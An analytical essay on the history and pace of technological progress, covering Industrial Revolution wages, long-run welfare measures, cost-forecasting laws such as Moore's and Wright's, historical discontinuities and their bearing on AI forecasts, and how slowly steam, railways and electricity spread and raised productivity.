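The length of the pause depends on how historians measure the cost of living. Allen uses a wage series by Charles Feinstein, while workers gain earlier in Gregory Clark's series. Gallardo-Albarrán and de Jong use a broader measure of welfare. According to a summary by AIER, an American free-market think tank, they find that living standards stagnated or fell slightly between 1750 and 1800, then rose by 39% between 1800 and 1850, more than the 32% rise in GDP per person. The 39% rise is hard to reconcile with the death records, because English life expectancy stayed at about 40 from the 1820s to the 1860s. All these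 historians still find several decades in which technology improved and most workers gained little.

The University of Leeds' *Was the Industrial Revolution Really Bad?* describes other economic historians who reply that these workers were poor because earlier centuries had lacked industry. That may be true, since a doubling of the population without new technology would probably have cut wages. But the pause in wage growth was just as long. Someone born in 1780 who lived to 60 saw the first steam railways, but over that lifetime pay rose by about 0.2% a year on Allen's figures.

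Worldwide, extreme poverty has also fallen more slowly than technology has improved. In a 2021 study for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Michail Moatsos priced a basket of basic food, heating and housing in each country. He estimated that 76% of people could not afford it in 1820 and 10% could not in 2018. An older study by Bourguignon and Morrisson, which used a line of a dollar a day, put the 1820 share at 84%. The gap between the two estimates is a fair indication of the uncertainty. Because the world's population grew about sevenfold, Moatsos's shares amount to roughly three quarters of a billion people in both years. The World Bank raised its poverty line to $3 a day in 2025, and about a tenth of the world still falls below it.

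### Muehlhauser's six measures

Averages like these are easier to interpret when compared with earlier centuries. In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Muehlhauser looked for measures of wellbeing that reach back to 1000 BCE. He wanted to include happiness and the quality of social life, but found no long-run data on either. The table lists the six measures he used and the basis for his figures before 1800.

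| Measure | Basis before 1800 |
|---|---|
| Life expectancy | An assumed line, rising slowly between 25 and 30 years |
| Income per person | Estimates by the economist Bradford DeLong |
| Share of people in extreme poverty | An assumed line, close to everyone |
| Energy use per person | Ian Morris's estimates for the most developed regions |
| War-making capacity | Morris's scores for the same regions |
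| Share of people living in democracies | Zero, because the dataset begins in 1800 |

All six measures are nearly flat for 2,800 years and then rise sharply. Muehlhauser finds it striking that they move together, since they could have varied independently.

Part of that agreement comes from how he drew the chart. Two of the lines are flat before 1800 by assumption, and a third because its data start there. Two more come from one historian. Only the income series is a separate set of estimates with visible ups and downs, and it exaggerates the rise. DeLong estimates that the average person lived on $90 to $200 a year until 1800 and on $6,539 in 2000, in 1990 prices. Taken literally, the early incomes are too low to live on. DeLong marked them down to allow for new goods that price indexes miss, following Nordhaus's argument about light. Angus Maddison's more conventional estimates, of about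 $670 in 1820 and $6,000 in 2000, show a ninefold rise, compared with DeLong's thirtyfold one.

The timing is also less uniform than the chart suggests. Most of the lines bend between 1800 and 1880, but Riley's and Our World in Data's figures put nearly all of the world's gain in life expectancy after 1900. These corrections don't overturn Muehlhauser's conclusion that no other change in recorded history was nearly as large. Income rose ninefold and life expectancy doubled, far more than in any earlier period on record, and the evidence on child deaths supports the view that little changed for a long time before then. Muehlhauser says that he assumes, and cannot prove, that the Industrial Revolution was the cause.

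### Morris's index

Morris, a historian at Stanford, built his index of social development to find out when the West pulled ahead of China. In *Social Development*, Morris (2010) defines the term as a group's ability to master its physical and intellectual environment and get things done. He states that the index does not measure happiness or moral worth.

He scores the leading regions of the East and the West on four traits: energy use per person, the size of the largest city (a stand-in for organisation), war-making capacity and information technology. The leading region changes over time, and in the West it is in the Middle East for most of history and in North America by 2000. For each trait, the side that did better in 2000 gets 250 points, and every earlier score is a fraction of that. The table gives his Western scores.

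| | 1 CE | 1700 | 1800 | 1900 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 33.8 | 34.9 | 41.4 | 100.3 | 250.0 |
| Largest city | 9.4 | 5.6 | 8.4 | 61.8 | 156.4 |
| War-making | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
| Information | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 250.0 |
| Total | 43.3 | 41.0 | 50.6 | 170.2 | 906.4 |

The West's score did not return to its Roman level until the eighteenth century. It grew by 0.2% a year in that century, 1.2% in the nineteenth and 1.7% in the twentieth, which looks like steady acceleration.

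The acceleration in Morris's scores over the last century depends entirely on war-making and information, the two traits that rest most on judgement. If we add up only energy and city size, growth slows from 1.2% a year in the nineteenth century to 0.9% in the twentieth. Morris judged the West 50 times as capable of war-making in 2000 as in 1900. Currie (2014) explains in *Developing Scales of Development* that Morris considered army sizes and weapons but did not calculate the war-making scores from them. Currie also objects that energy generally makes up 75% or more of the total, even though the traits are weighted equally. That is true up to 1800, but by 2000 energy makes up little more than a quarter, and war-making and information together make up more than half.

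Morris thinks his scores are probably within 10% of the truth and certainly within 20%, because larger errors would produce absurd results, such as Rome under Augustus nearly matching the Japan of 1900. This test works reasonably well for his own question, and Currie finds that city sizes alone give much the same ranking of East and West. But the test is little help with growth rates, because nobody can say whether an army with nuclear missiles is 50 or 500 times as powerful as one with rifles. So although the index is good evidence of a very large change after 1800, it is poor evidence that the pace kept rising after 1900.

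### Whether daily life now changes more slowly

The economist Robert Gordon argues that the pace of improvement has fallen in the United States. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he calls the years from 1870 to 1970 a "special century" because they transformed the home in ways that can happen only once. He cites a calculation from 1886 that a North Carolina housewife walked 148 miles a year carrying 36 tons of water. Indoor taps ended this work, so later improvements to them could not save the same labor again.

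| Share of American homes with | 1890 | 1920 | 1940 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running water | 24% | – | 70% | 98% |
| Electricity | almost none | 35% | 79% | over 99% |
| Mechanical refrigerator | none | under 1% | 44% | almost all |

The 1940 figures come from the first national housing census, and the earlier ones are rougher. Scientific American's *Despite What You Might Think, Major Technological Changes Are Coming More Slowly* (Wade Roush, 2019) summarises Gordon's view that the key technologies of modern life were in place by 1970, with computing the only notable exception since. The article also lists inventions stuck at the prototype stage, but parts of the list are now inaccurate. American regulators had already approved a gene therapy in 2017, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities.

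Tom Murphy, a physicist, makes the same case with a thought experiment in *You Call this Progress?*, published on Do the Math. One person falls asleep in 1885 and wakes in 1950, and another sleeps from 1950 to 2015. The first finds cars, aircraft, radio, television, electric cookers and atomic bombs. The second finds mobile phones, computers and satellite navigation, but recognises most things in the house. Murphy thinks the first is obviously more bewildered. He accepts that the internet has been transformative, but considers it a refinement of machines that already existed.

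The experiment tests how strange objects look, which is a poor guide to their importance. Vaccines and contraceptive pills are important but would not look strange to anyone. The count of inventions also depends on a judgment about which are new and which are refinements. By Murphy's strict standard, the television of 1950 was a refinement of radio. His second sleeper also woke too early to see computer programs that hold a conversation, though Alan Turing was already writing about such machines in 1950.

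The evidence on housework supports Gordon less than one might expect. Stanley Lebergott's widely repeated estimate is that American households spent 58 hours a week on cooking, cleaning and laundry in 1900 and 18 in 1975. Valerie Ramey's 2009 study, which draws on time diaries, found a much smaller change. Women of working age did about six hours less housework a week in 1965 than in 1900, and another 12 hours less by 2005, while men did 13 hours more over the whole period. Taps and washing machines reduced the heaviest labour, but families also washed clothes more often and stopped employing servants. On Ramey's figures, most of the fall in women's housework came after 1965, when Gordon's special century was nearly over.

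American health has improved more slowly since 1950. Life expectancy rose by 21 years between 1900 and 1950, by about nine between 1950 and 2000, and by about two between 2000 and 2024. Infant deaths fell from about 100 per thousand births in 1915 to 29 in 1950, 7 in 2000 and 5.5 in 2024. Some of the slowdown in infant deaths was unavoidable, since a rate of 29 cannot fall by another 71. But the percentage decline has also slowed, from about 3.5% a year before 1950 to 3% in the next half-century and 1% since. Life expectancy is also becoming harder to raise. Muehlhauser cites an estimate that curing every cancer would add only 2.83 years to American life expectancy, because most of the people saved would be old enough to die of something else fairly soon.

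The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, disputes the pessimists. In a 2014 newspaper essay, he argued that official statistics suit an economy of steel and wheat and miss much of what people gain from information, which is often free. The statistics do miss these gains, but they also missed much of the value of clean water and refrigeration, so mismeasurement could explain the slowdown only if it had grown. It also cannot explain the figures for life expectancy, which do not depend on prices.

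Mokyr (2013) also looks to the future in *Technopessimism Is Bunk*. He accepts that the easiest inventions have been made, but says that science keeps producing tools that put harder ones within reach. Telescopes and vacuum pumps made the scientific revolution possible, and researchers now have far better tools in gene sequencers, computers and almost free storage and search. New technology also creates problems that call for more invention, as coal did with smog. This is a good reason to expect progress to continue, though Mokyr acknowledges that nothing guarantees it. It does not establish that daily life has been changing faster.

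Roser's claim that the world can change greatly within a lifetime holds even for the period Gordon finds disappointing. Since 1950, American income per person has more than quadrupled, life expectancy has risen by 11 years and infant deaths have fallen by four fifths. The claim was less true for an English labourer born in 1780, so rapid invention does not guarantee that most people's lives will improve much before they die. The American record after 1950 gives little support to the stronger claim that daily life changes faster with each generation.

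Most of the world went through the changes of Gordon's special century later than the United States did. Chinese cities went from about 7 refrigerators per hundred households in 1985 to 80 in 2000, a change that took roughly 20 years in American homes, starting in 1930. A Chinese city dweller born in 1950 has therefore seen daily life change more than an American of the same age. But much of that change came from adopting inventions that already existed, so it is weak evidence about how fast new ones appear.

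## How steadily technologies improve and how often they jump

How fast technology seems to improve depends on whether we look at, say, the price of light, which suggests rapid progress, or the speed of airliners, which suggests almost none. Researchers can guard against picking famous cases by collecting records for dozens of technologies and treating them all alike. These collections include transistors, but also products that weren't chosen for a dramatic history, such as polyester fibre and Japanese beer. They still aren't random samples, because they include only technologies for which somebody kept figures.

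### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later ran the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. Forecasters now use "Moore's law" more loosely, for any technology whose cost falls exponentially with time. If *c*₀ is today's cost and *a* is the yearly rate of decline, the cost after *t* years is

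*c*(*t*) = *c*₀ e^(−*at*)

In 1936 Theodore Wright had proposed a different rule for aeroplanes. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. If *x* is cumulative production as a multiple of today's, the cost is

*c*(*x*) = *c*₀ *x*^(−*w*)

and each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−*w*).

Solar panel prices can illustrate both laws. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, put the price at $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 and 82 cents in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. Since 1980 the price had fallen by about 10% a year. Under Moore's law with *a* = 0.10, a price of 82 cents falls to 74 cents after one year and 41 cents after seven. As a hypothetical example of Wright's law, if each doubling of cumulative production cuts the price by 20%, *w* is about 0.32 and the price falls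 from 82 cents to 66 after one doubling, 52 after two and 42 after three.

If cumulative production doubles every 2.2 years, three doublings take a little under seven years, and the two laws give the same forecast. Devendra Sahal pointed out that whenever cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate *g*, Wright's law turns into Moore's law with *a* = *wg*.

The laws still have different practical implications. Under Moore's law, a government that wants cheap solar power can wait. Under Wright's law, panels get cheaper only if someone keeps making them, so subsidies that raise production will lower their price sooner.

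### Testing the laws on years already past

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested the two laws and four others on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They used hindcasting, which meant fitting each law to the data up to some past year, forecasting later costs and comparing the forecasts with the actual costs. They repeated this for every possible starting year.

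One rival, Goddard's law, relates cost to annual production, on the theory that bigger factories make each unit more cheaply. Another uses both annual and cumulative production. A third is Wright's law with a one-year delay. The last, from Nordhaus, combines time with cumulative production. It fitted past data well but forecast badly, which suggests it had been fitting noise, and Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison because of its poor forecasts.

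Wright's law forecast best. Moore's law came close, though it did slightly worse over long periods, and Goddard's law did worse over short ones. These differences are small. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) similarly found in a later test that Wright's law is only slightly more accurate than Moore's, and that when one overshoots, the other usually does too.

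The two laws nearly tie because production of almost every technology in the sample grew roughly exponentially, which is Sahal's condition for them to coincide. To separate them, researchers need a case in which production suddenly surged or collapsed, such as the Second World War. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) cites a study of American military production during the war in which growing experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to falling costs. Neither law alone, then, seems to explain the fall.

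Nagy and colleagues also estimated how quickly forecasts deteriorate. From data ending in 2009, they forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The likely error grows from a factor of two for 2020 to about five for 2030.

### Why forecasts get worse with distance

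Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for this deterioration. They treat the logarithm of cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) − *a* + *n*(*t*)

Each year the log cost falls by the drift *a* and moves up or down by a random shock *n* with standard deviation *K*. Shocks are permanent. If a silicon shortage makes panels 20% more expensive this year, the model's forecast for next year starts from the higher price rather than returning to the old trend line.

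To forecast τ years ahead, one takes today's log cost and subtracts the estimated drift τ times. The result can go wrong for two reasons. First, new shocks arrive every year. They are independent, so their variances add up to *K*²τ. Second, the drift is only an estimate, the average of *m* past yearly changes, and its variance is *K*²/*m*. The forecaster repeats the same mistake about the drift every year, so it grows in proportion to τ and its variance in proportion to τ². Adding the two gives

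variance of the forecast error = *K*² (τ + τ²/*m*)

The two terms are equal when τ = *m*. In a ten-year forecast based on ten years of data, a wrong trend therefore adds as much error as new surprises do. In longer forecasts from the same data, the wrong trend adds more.

For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes up to 2013, with *a* = 0.10 and *K* = 0.15. The central forecast for 2030, 17 years ahead, is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or 15 cents a watt. The shocks contribute 17 to the bracket and the uncertain drift contributes 17²/33, or 8.8. Multiplying the total of 25.8 by 0.15² gives a variance of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.76. The 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations either side on the logarithmic scale, a factor of 4.4, so it runs from about 3 to 67 cents. With only five years of data, the drift term would have been 58 instead of 8.8.

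Even this range is too narrow, because good and bad years tend to come in runs in the real records, so shocks accumulate faster than they would if they were independent. Once Farmer and Lafond allow for this, the standard deviation for 2030 rises to about 1.03 and the range widens to between 2 cents and $1.13. They put the chance that panels will cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%, compared with little more than 1% under the simpler formula.

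The method was tested with 6,391 hindcasts on 53 technologies, each using just five yearly changes and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew much as the formula predicts. Over the longest periods, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast, but few of the records are long enough to test this.

The choice of technologies makes the method look better than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 that showed no statistically clear improvement, including crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity. In their data the cost of nuclear electricity rose by about 14% a year. They decided which to drop using each technology's complete record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Their test is therefore good evidence that technologies with a falling cost tend to keep getting cheaper, but it provides little evidence about whether a new technology will start getting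 cheaper.

Technologies that improve quickly are also harder to forecast. In the 53 records, *K* has a strong positive correlation with the rate of improvement. With the same number of years of data, a forecaster should expect larger errors from extending a very steep trend than from extending a slow one, such as the price of beer.

### Steady improvement is not acceleration

Most of these records fit exponential growth well and show little sign of hyperbolic growth. Computers are an important exception. Over longer spans they improved faster than exponentially, according to Farmer and Lafond, so Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for periods of 50 years or less.

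The records also show little sign of lasting slowdowns. Singh and colleagues apply Kurzweil's argument about successive S-curves to one field at a time, arguing that individual products level off but the field as a whole keeps improving. The argument holds up over the few decades that most records cover, but it would have looked equally good for the speed of passenger travel in 1958, before progress there slowed.

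### How widely the rates differ

Singh and colleagues tried to estimate how fast nearly every technology improves. Researchers had measured performance directly in only about 30 fields, so Singh's team looked for a proxy in patent data. They sorted about five million American patents granted between 1976 and 2015 into 1,757 fields, then calculated how central each patent was in the citation network. A patent is central if many chains of citations from older inventions to newer ones pass through it.

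Among the 30 measured technologies, fields with more central patents had improved faster. An earlier test had found a correlation of 0.8 between a similar centrality measure and the logarithm of the improvement rate. Singh and colleagues fitted a formula to the 30 measured technologies and applied it to all 1,757.

| Field | Estimated improvement per year |
|---|---|
| Candles | 2.8% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 7.1% |
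| Batteries and fuel cells | 13.3% |
| Internal combustion engines | 14.0% |
| Semiconductor devices | 42.6% |
| Mobile networking | 109.9% |
| Network management software | 228.8% |

The average improvement rate across fields is 19% a year, but a few very fast fields raise it. More than 60% of fields improve by less than 12.5% a year. Only 201 exceed 36.5%, the rate Singh and colleagues use for integrated chips, and most of the 20 fastest involve software.

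The highest estimates deserve little trust. Improvement of 228.8% a year would make network software about 150,000 times better in a decade, and it is hard to say what that would mean. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have rarely measured software performance over long periods, so the formula is extrapolating where there is the least data to check it against. The formula is also sensitive to small changes in centrality, which runs from 0 to 1, since a rise of 0.1 in a field's average nearly doubles its estimated rate.

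Direct measurements give similar results, which makes the slower estimates more credible. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) describes 73 performance measures in 28 fields, all improving roughly exponentially but at widely varying rates. In Farmer and Lafond's cost data, only five of the 53 technologies became cheaper by more than about 11% a year: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. Their costs fell by 30% to 57% a year.

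### Smil's objection

Vaclav Smil, who studies the history of energy, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse* (2015) that the rapid improvement of chips has given people unjustified expectations of other technologies. Food, energy, materials and transport improve much more slowly. Most of his examples improve by between 1.5% and 3% a year, less than a tenth of the pace of chips. American corn yields have risen by 2% a year since 1950, and the efficiency of steam-driven power generation rose by about 1.5% a year during the twentieth century. New American cars became 2.5% more fuel-efficient each year between 1973 and 2014. The energy needed to make a tonne of steel fell by 1.7% a year between 1950 and 2010.

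His selection leans towards slow improvement because he chose mature industries and mainly measured physical efficiency, which has a ceiling. A power station that turns 40% of its heat into electricity can improve its efficiency by at most a factor of 2.5, whereas a solar panel can become a hundred times cheaper. This helps explain why his rates are so far below the 19% average in the patent study.

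He is right about computing, though. In both of the larger collections, only a small minority of fields improve as fast as chips, and they cluster around computing and communications. Anyone who predicts cheap housing or fast drug trials from Moore's law needs a reason to expect those fields to improve as chips have.

The patent average is also a poor guide to living standards. It gives candles and semiconductors equal weight, regardless of how much people spend on each, and doubling a technology's technical performance rarely doubles its value to users. Technologies can therefore improve by an average of 19% a year while incomes grow by 2%.

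### Counting jumps

A trend that is steady on average could still include occasional jumps. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for such jumps because a sudden one in AI would leave people little time to prepare. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct.

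The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything bigger large. They called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to be a definite break from it.

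They found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) adds five events that caused robust jumps of between 10 and 100 years. The table lists some of the large jumps.

| Year | Development | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1858 | First Atlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
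| 1919 | First non-stop flight across the Atlantic | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | A new ceramic superconductor | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Several famous inventions caused no such jump. Penicillin did not move American syphilis deaths as much as ten years ahead of their trend. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was only 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend. The capacity of Atlantic cables grew enormously but never jumped ten years ahead of its trend.

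The size of a jump depends heavily on the growth curve researchers assume. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship size had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if it had been growing hyperbolically. The jump also depends on what they measure. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure ever built, but 54 years ahead counting only structures still standing at the time.

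Most of the jumps are in features such as size, height and speed. AI Impacts found no large jumps in the six trends that track how well a product does its job, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day. Nuclear weapons released vastly more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar, so a jump in a technical measure does not always bring a similar jump in usefulness.

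The bigger problem is that AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. Discover magazine reported that AI Impacts offered rewards of $50 to $500 for strong examples. In a project description that the forecaster Nuño Sempere quotes in *Discontinuous Progress*, the group asked for technologies that might have caused a jump "on any metric". Researchers who can search every measure of a technology will find a jump more easily than those who choose one in advance. AI Impacts therefore treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound, although it may have missed jumps in trends it followed for only a short time.

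### What the base rate means for AI

On average, each trend had about 0.001 large, robust jumps a year. At that rate, a measure chosen in advance has about a 2% chance of such a jump in the next 20 years, and the way the trends were selected suggests the true figure is lower. Anyone who expects a particular measure of AI to gain a century's progress at once therefore needs a specific reason. But researchers track AI with many measures, and 50 measures followed for 20 years would produce about one large jump at the same rate, so a single jump would not show that AI as a whole had left its trend.

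The study found no jump of ten years or more in either of its two AI trends, which were the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in an image recognition contest. The neural network AlexNet won that contest in 2012, which helped start the current wave of AI. The absence of a jump in the contest results offers limited reassurance, because there were only two years of data before AlexNet, and Farmer and Lafond's formula shows that a trend fitted to so few years can establish little.

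Measuring jumps in years of progress at the previous rate also hides large changes in fast-moving fields. A sudden doubling is a jump of nearly 700 years if the measure had been growing by 0.1% a year. If it had been growing by 30% a year, the jump is less than three years, which is too small to count as even moderate. A measure that normally doubles every year would have to increase about a thousandfold at once to count as a ten-year jump. Change can also be rapid without a jump, since steady growth of 50% a year multiplies a quantity by more than 3,000 in 20 years.

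A trend can also become steeper without jumping much. The number of books produced in Western Europe had been doubling every 104 years, and soon after the invention of the printing press it began doubling every 43 years. Forecasters who expect AI to speed up research are mainly predicting this kind of change. The number of jumps in the 38 trends is poor evidence for or against that prediction, because none of the trends tracks a technology that could do its own research and development.

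## How long inventions take to spread and to raise productivity

A technology can improve every year and still do little for the economy until many people use it well. Economists have estimated how long people took to adopt earlier inventions and how long output took to respond.

### When technologies arrive and how much people use them

Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, used records from 1820 to 2003 to estimate adoption lags, the time between a technology's invention and its use in a given country, for 15 technologies in 166 countries. The technologies range from steamships and telegraphs to mobile phones and MRI scanners. The average lag was 47 years and the median was 35. In the version published in 2010, the average is 45.

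Few countries recorded when they adopted each technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from the shape of the curve of its use over time. Just after a country adopts steamships, its merchants can quickly bring in many improved designs, and tonnage climbs steeply. Later, each new design adds proportionally less, and the curve flattens. If tonnage is still climbing steeply in one country after it has flattened in another, the first country probably adopted steamships later. The height of the curve doesn't affect the estimate, so a poor country with few ships can still count as an early adopter. For steam and motor ships, whose invention they date to an American patent of 1788, Comin and Hobijn estimate adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

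The method often fails. Comin and Hobijn had enough data for 1,278 country-technology pairs, but in nearly a third of them the curve implied adoption more than ten years before the technology was invented. They dropped these cases and a few imprecise ones. Some of the failures come from African countries that went through decolonisation or civil war. Lags there may well have been long, in which case the true average lag is higher.

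Newer technologies have reached countries sooner after their invention. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, the lag between invention and adoption was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later. The data exaggerate this trend somewhat, because records that end in 2003 cannot include a 50-year lag for the internet. But Comin and Hobijn found almost the same slope among technologies invented before 1950, where this problem is much smaller, so the acceleration seems to have begun long before computers. The trend also has to end, as they acknowledge, because a 15-year lag shrinking at this rate would reach zero for technologies invented 35 years later.

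Diffusion depends on both when a technology arrives in a country and how intensively it is used there. Comin and Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2018) extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and also used the height of each curve to estimate intensity of use. Over two centuries, poor countries closed much of the gap in arrival times. The mean lag was 130 years for the mechanical spindles of 1779, a figure highlighted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, which is far longer than the lag for any recent invention. But poor countries fell further behind in how much they used the technologies they adopted.

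According to the passages quoted in *technologies and their diffusion* (2018), a blog post on the study, countries outside the West used technologies about 47% as intensively as Western ones. Differences in when technologies arrived and how intensively countries used them together account for around 75% of the divergence in incomes between 1820 and 2000. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, repeated the analysis with 31 technologies and found similar results, with an average lag of 41 years and an intensity of 53% in developing economies.

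An earlier paper, *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, seems to contradict this. It found that countries' use of a typical technology converges by about 4% a year, which would halve the gap in 17 years. Both results can hold if countries catch up in their use of any one technology while new technologies keep appearing in which poor countries start well behind. For forecasters, the date a technology reaches a country is a poor guide to how much its people will produce with it.

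### Steam

Steam took decades to raise output even in Britain, where much of the technology originated. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimates how much steam added to the growth of British output per worker, using the approach economists have applied to computers.

A technology can raise output per worker because workers get more of it or because it becomes cheaper to supply. Crafts estimated the first effect for steam by multiplying the growth of steam horsepower per worker by the share of national income from steam engines. Between 1850 and 1870, horsepower per worker grew by 5.2% a year and the income share was 1.2%, so the extra engines added about 0.06 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker.

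For the second effect, he calculated how much more the horsepower in use at the end of a period would have cost at the earlier price. In 1900 prices, a horsepower cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. At the 1870 cost, the 9.7 million horsepower in use in 1910 would have cost another £38 million a year, or 1.8% of GDP. Spread over 40 years, that saving comes to about 0.05 percentage points a year. The table gives his totals for both effects, in percentage points a year.

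| | Stationary engines | Railways | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. If we add up the yearly contributions, steam raised output per worker by about 1% in the 70 years before 1830 and by about 22% in the 80 years after. It contributed most between 1850 and 1870, about 80 to 100 years after the patent.

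Early steam engines were too expensive to run in most places. A Newcomen engine, which preceded Watt's, burned about 30 pounds of coal an hour for each horsepower (Crafts's text has "per year", which must be a slip). Watt's engine burned 12.5. Engines working at higher pressure cut this to 5 pounds by the mid-nineteenth century, but they needed stronger boilers, which textile mills could not buy at a reasonable price until the 1840s. Waterwheels remained good value, and in 1830 Britain got as much power from water as from steam, about 160,000 horsepower each. By 1870 it had more than two million horsepower of steam, but nearly half of that was in mines and cotton mills, and farms had hardly any.

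Crafts left out spillovers, the productivity gains that steam made possible elsewhere in the economy without engine makers being paid for them. Including them would probably strengthen his conclusion about timing. The main textile inventions before 1850 had been designed for other sources of power, and canals already linked the industrial cities. Later engines, which delivered power more smoothly and efficiently, helped manufacturers build larger factories and cluster together.

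Computers had a larger effect than steam, and sooner. Crafts cites estimates by the economists Oliner and Sichel that computing and telecommunications equipment added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, and nearly 1.8 between 1996 and 2001. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, which overstates computers' contribution by perhaps 0.2 points, but even with that subtracted, the earlier figure exceeds steam's highest contribution. Crafts suggests that economists in the 1980s, who were puzzled that computers seemed to do so little for productivity, had expected too much.

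### Railways

Crafts took his method for valuing cheaper steam power from Robert Fogel's 1964 book on American railways. Fogel estimated how much more it would have cost in 1890 to move the same goods by river, canal and wagon, and called this extra cost the social saving. If moving a tonne of wheat costs $5 by rail and $8 by the next best route, the social saving is $3 per tonne. Fogel considered the total an upper limit on what the country would have lost without railways, because people would have avoided some of the extra cost by shipping less or moving closer to water. His total was only about 2.7% of national output.

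Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, checked Fogel's estimate using the price of farmland. They calculated how cheaply each county could reach buyers across the whole transport network, and how much land values rose when access improved. They estimated that removing the railways would have cut the total value of American farmland by 60%. Because income from farmland was a modest part of the economy, the yearly loss would have been only about 3.2% of output, which is close to Fogel's figure despite the very different method.

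The large revision came when researchers included manufacturing. In *Growth Off the Rails*, Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) used census records to show that factories spent on average about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for each dollar of revenue. They infer from this gap that factories were too small, perhaps because owners could not borrow enough or kept prices high. Suppose a new railway line leads a factory to spend $80 more and sell $100 more. The country gains the extra $20, but Fogel's comparison of freight costs leaves it out, so the social saving is no longer an upper limit on the gain from railways.

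With the American population held fixed, Hornbeck and Rotemberg put this indirect gain at 5.5% of output in 1890. Adding Fogel's 2.7% brings the total to about three times his estimate. If fewer people would have immigrated without railways, the loss from not having them rises to 27%. But here they assume workers are equally well off with or without railways, so the 27% mostly measures how much larger the economy became, rather than how much richer each worker was. Both figures also depend on how well the census recorded costs, because if it missed some, factories were closer to the right size than they looked.

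The same objection applies to Crafts's estimates for steam engines, which rely partly on social savings, but it affects their size much more than their timing. Even if the true contribution between 1800 and 1830 was three times as large as he calculated, it would have been only 0.06 percentage points a year. The railway estimates are for 1890, six decades after the first lines opened, so they provide little evidence about how early the gains began.

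### Electricity

Electric power took about 40 years to have its main effect. New York and London had generating stations by 1881. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) reports that in 1899 about 3% of American homes had electric light and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Motors took roughly another two decades to supply half of that power.

Much of the delay came from the layout of factories. In a steam factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and leather belts connected the shafts to each machine. Sending power over long distances wasted much of it, so owners stacked the work on several floors around the engine. According to History News Network, all the belts ran at the same speed and the flow of work depended on the engine. Owners had to put each machine where it could get power, even if the next step in production was two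 floors up.

Many factory owners first used electricity by replacing the steam engine with one big motor and keeping the shafts and belts. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a blog post on David's paper, says this swap brought almost no gain. The large gains came when each machine got its own motor. Owners could then take down the shafts, build lighter factories on a single floor and arrange machines in the order of the work. They could also stop one machine without stopping the others. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces this change between 1880 and 1930, and argues that getting more output from workers and equipment mattered more than saving energy. Steam supplied about 80% of the power used to drive factory machinery in 1900, but by 1929 electric motors supplied 78%.

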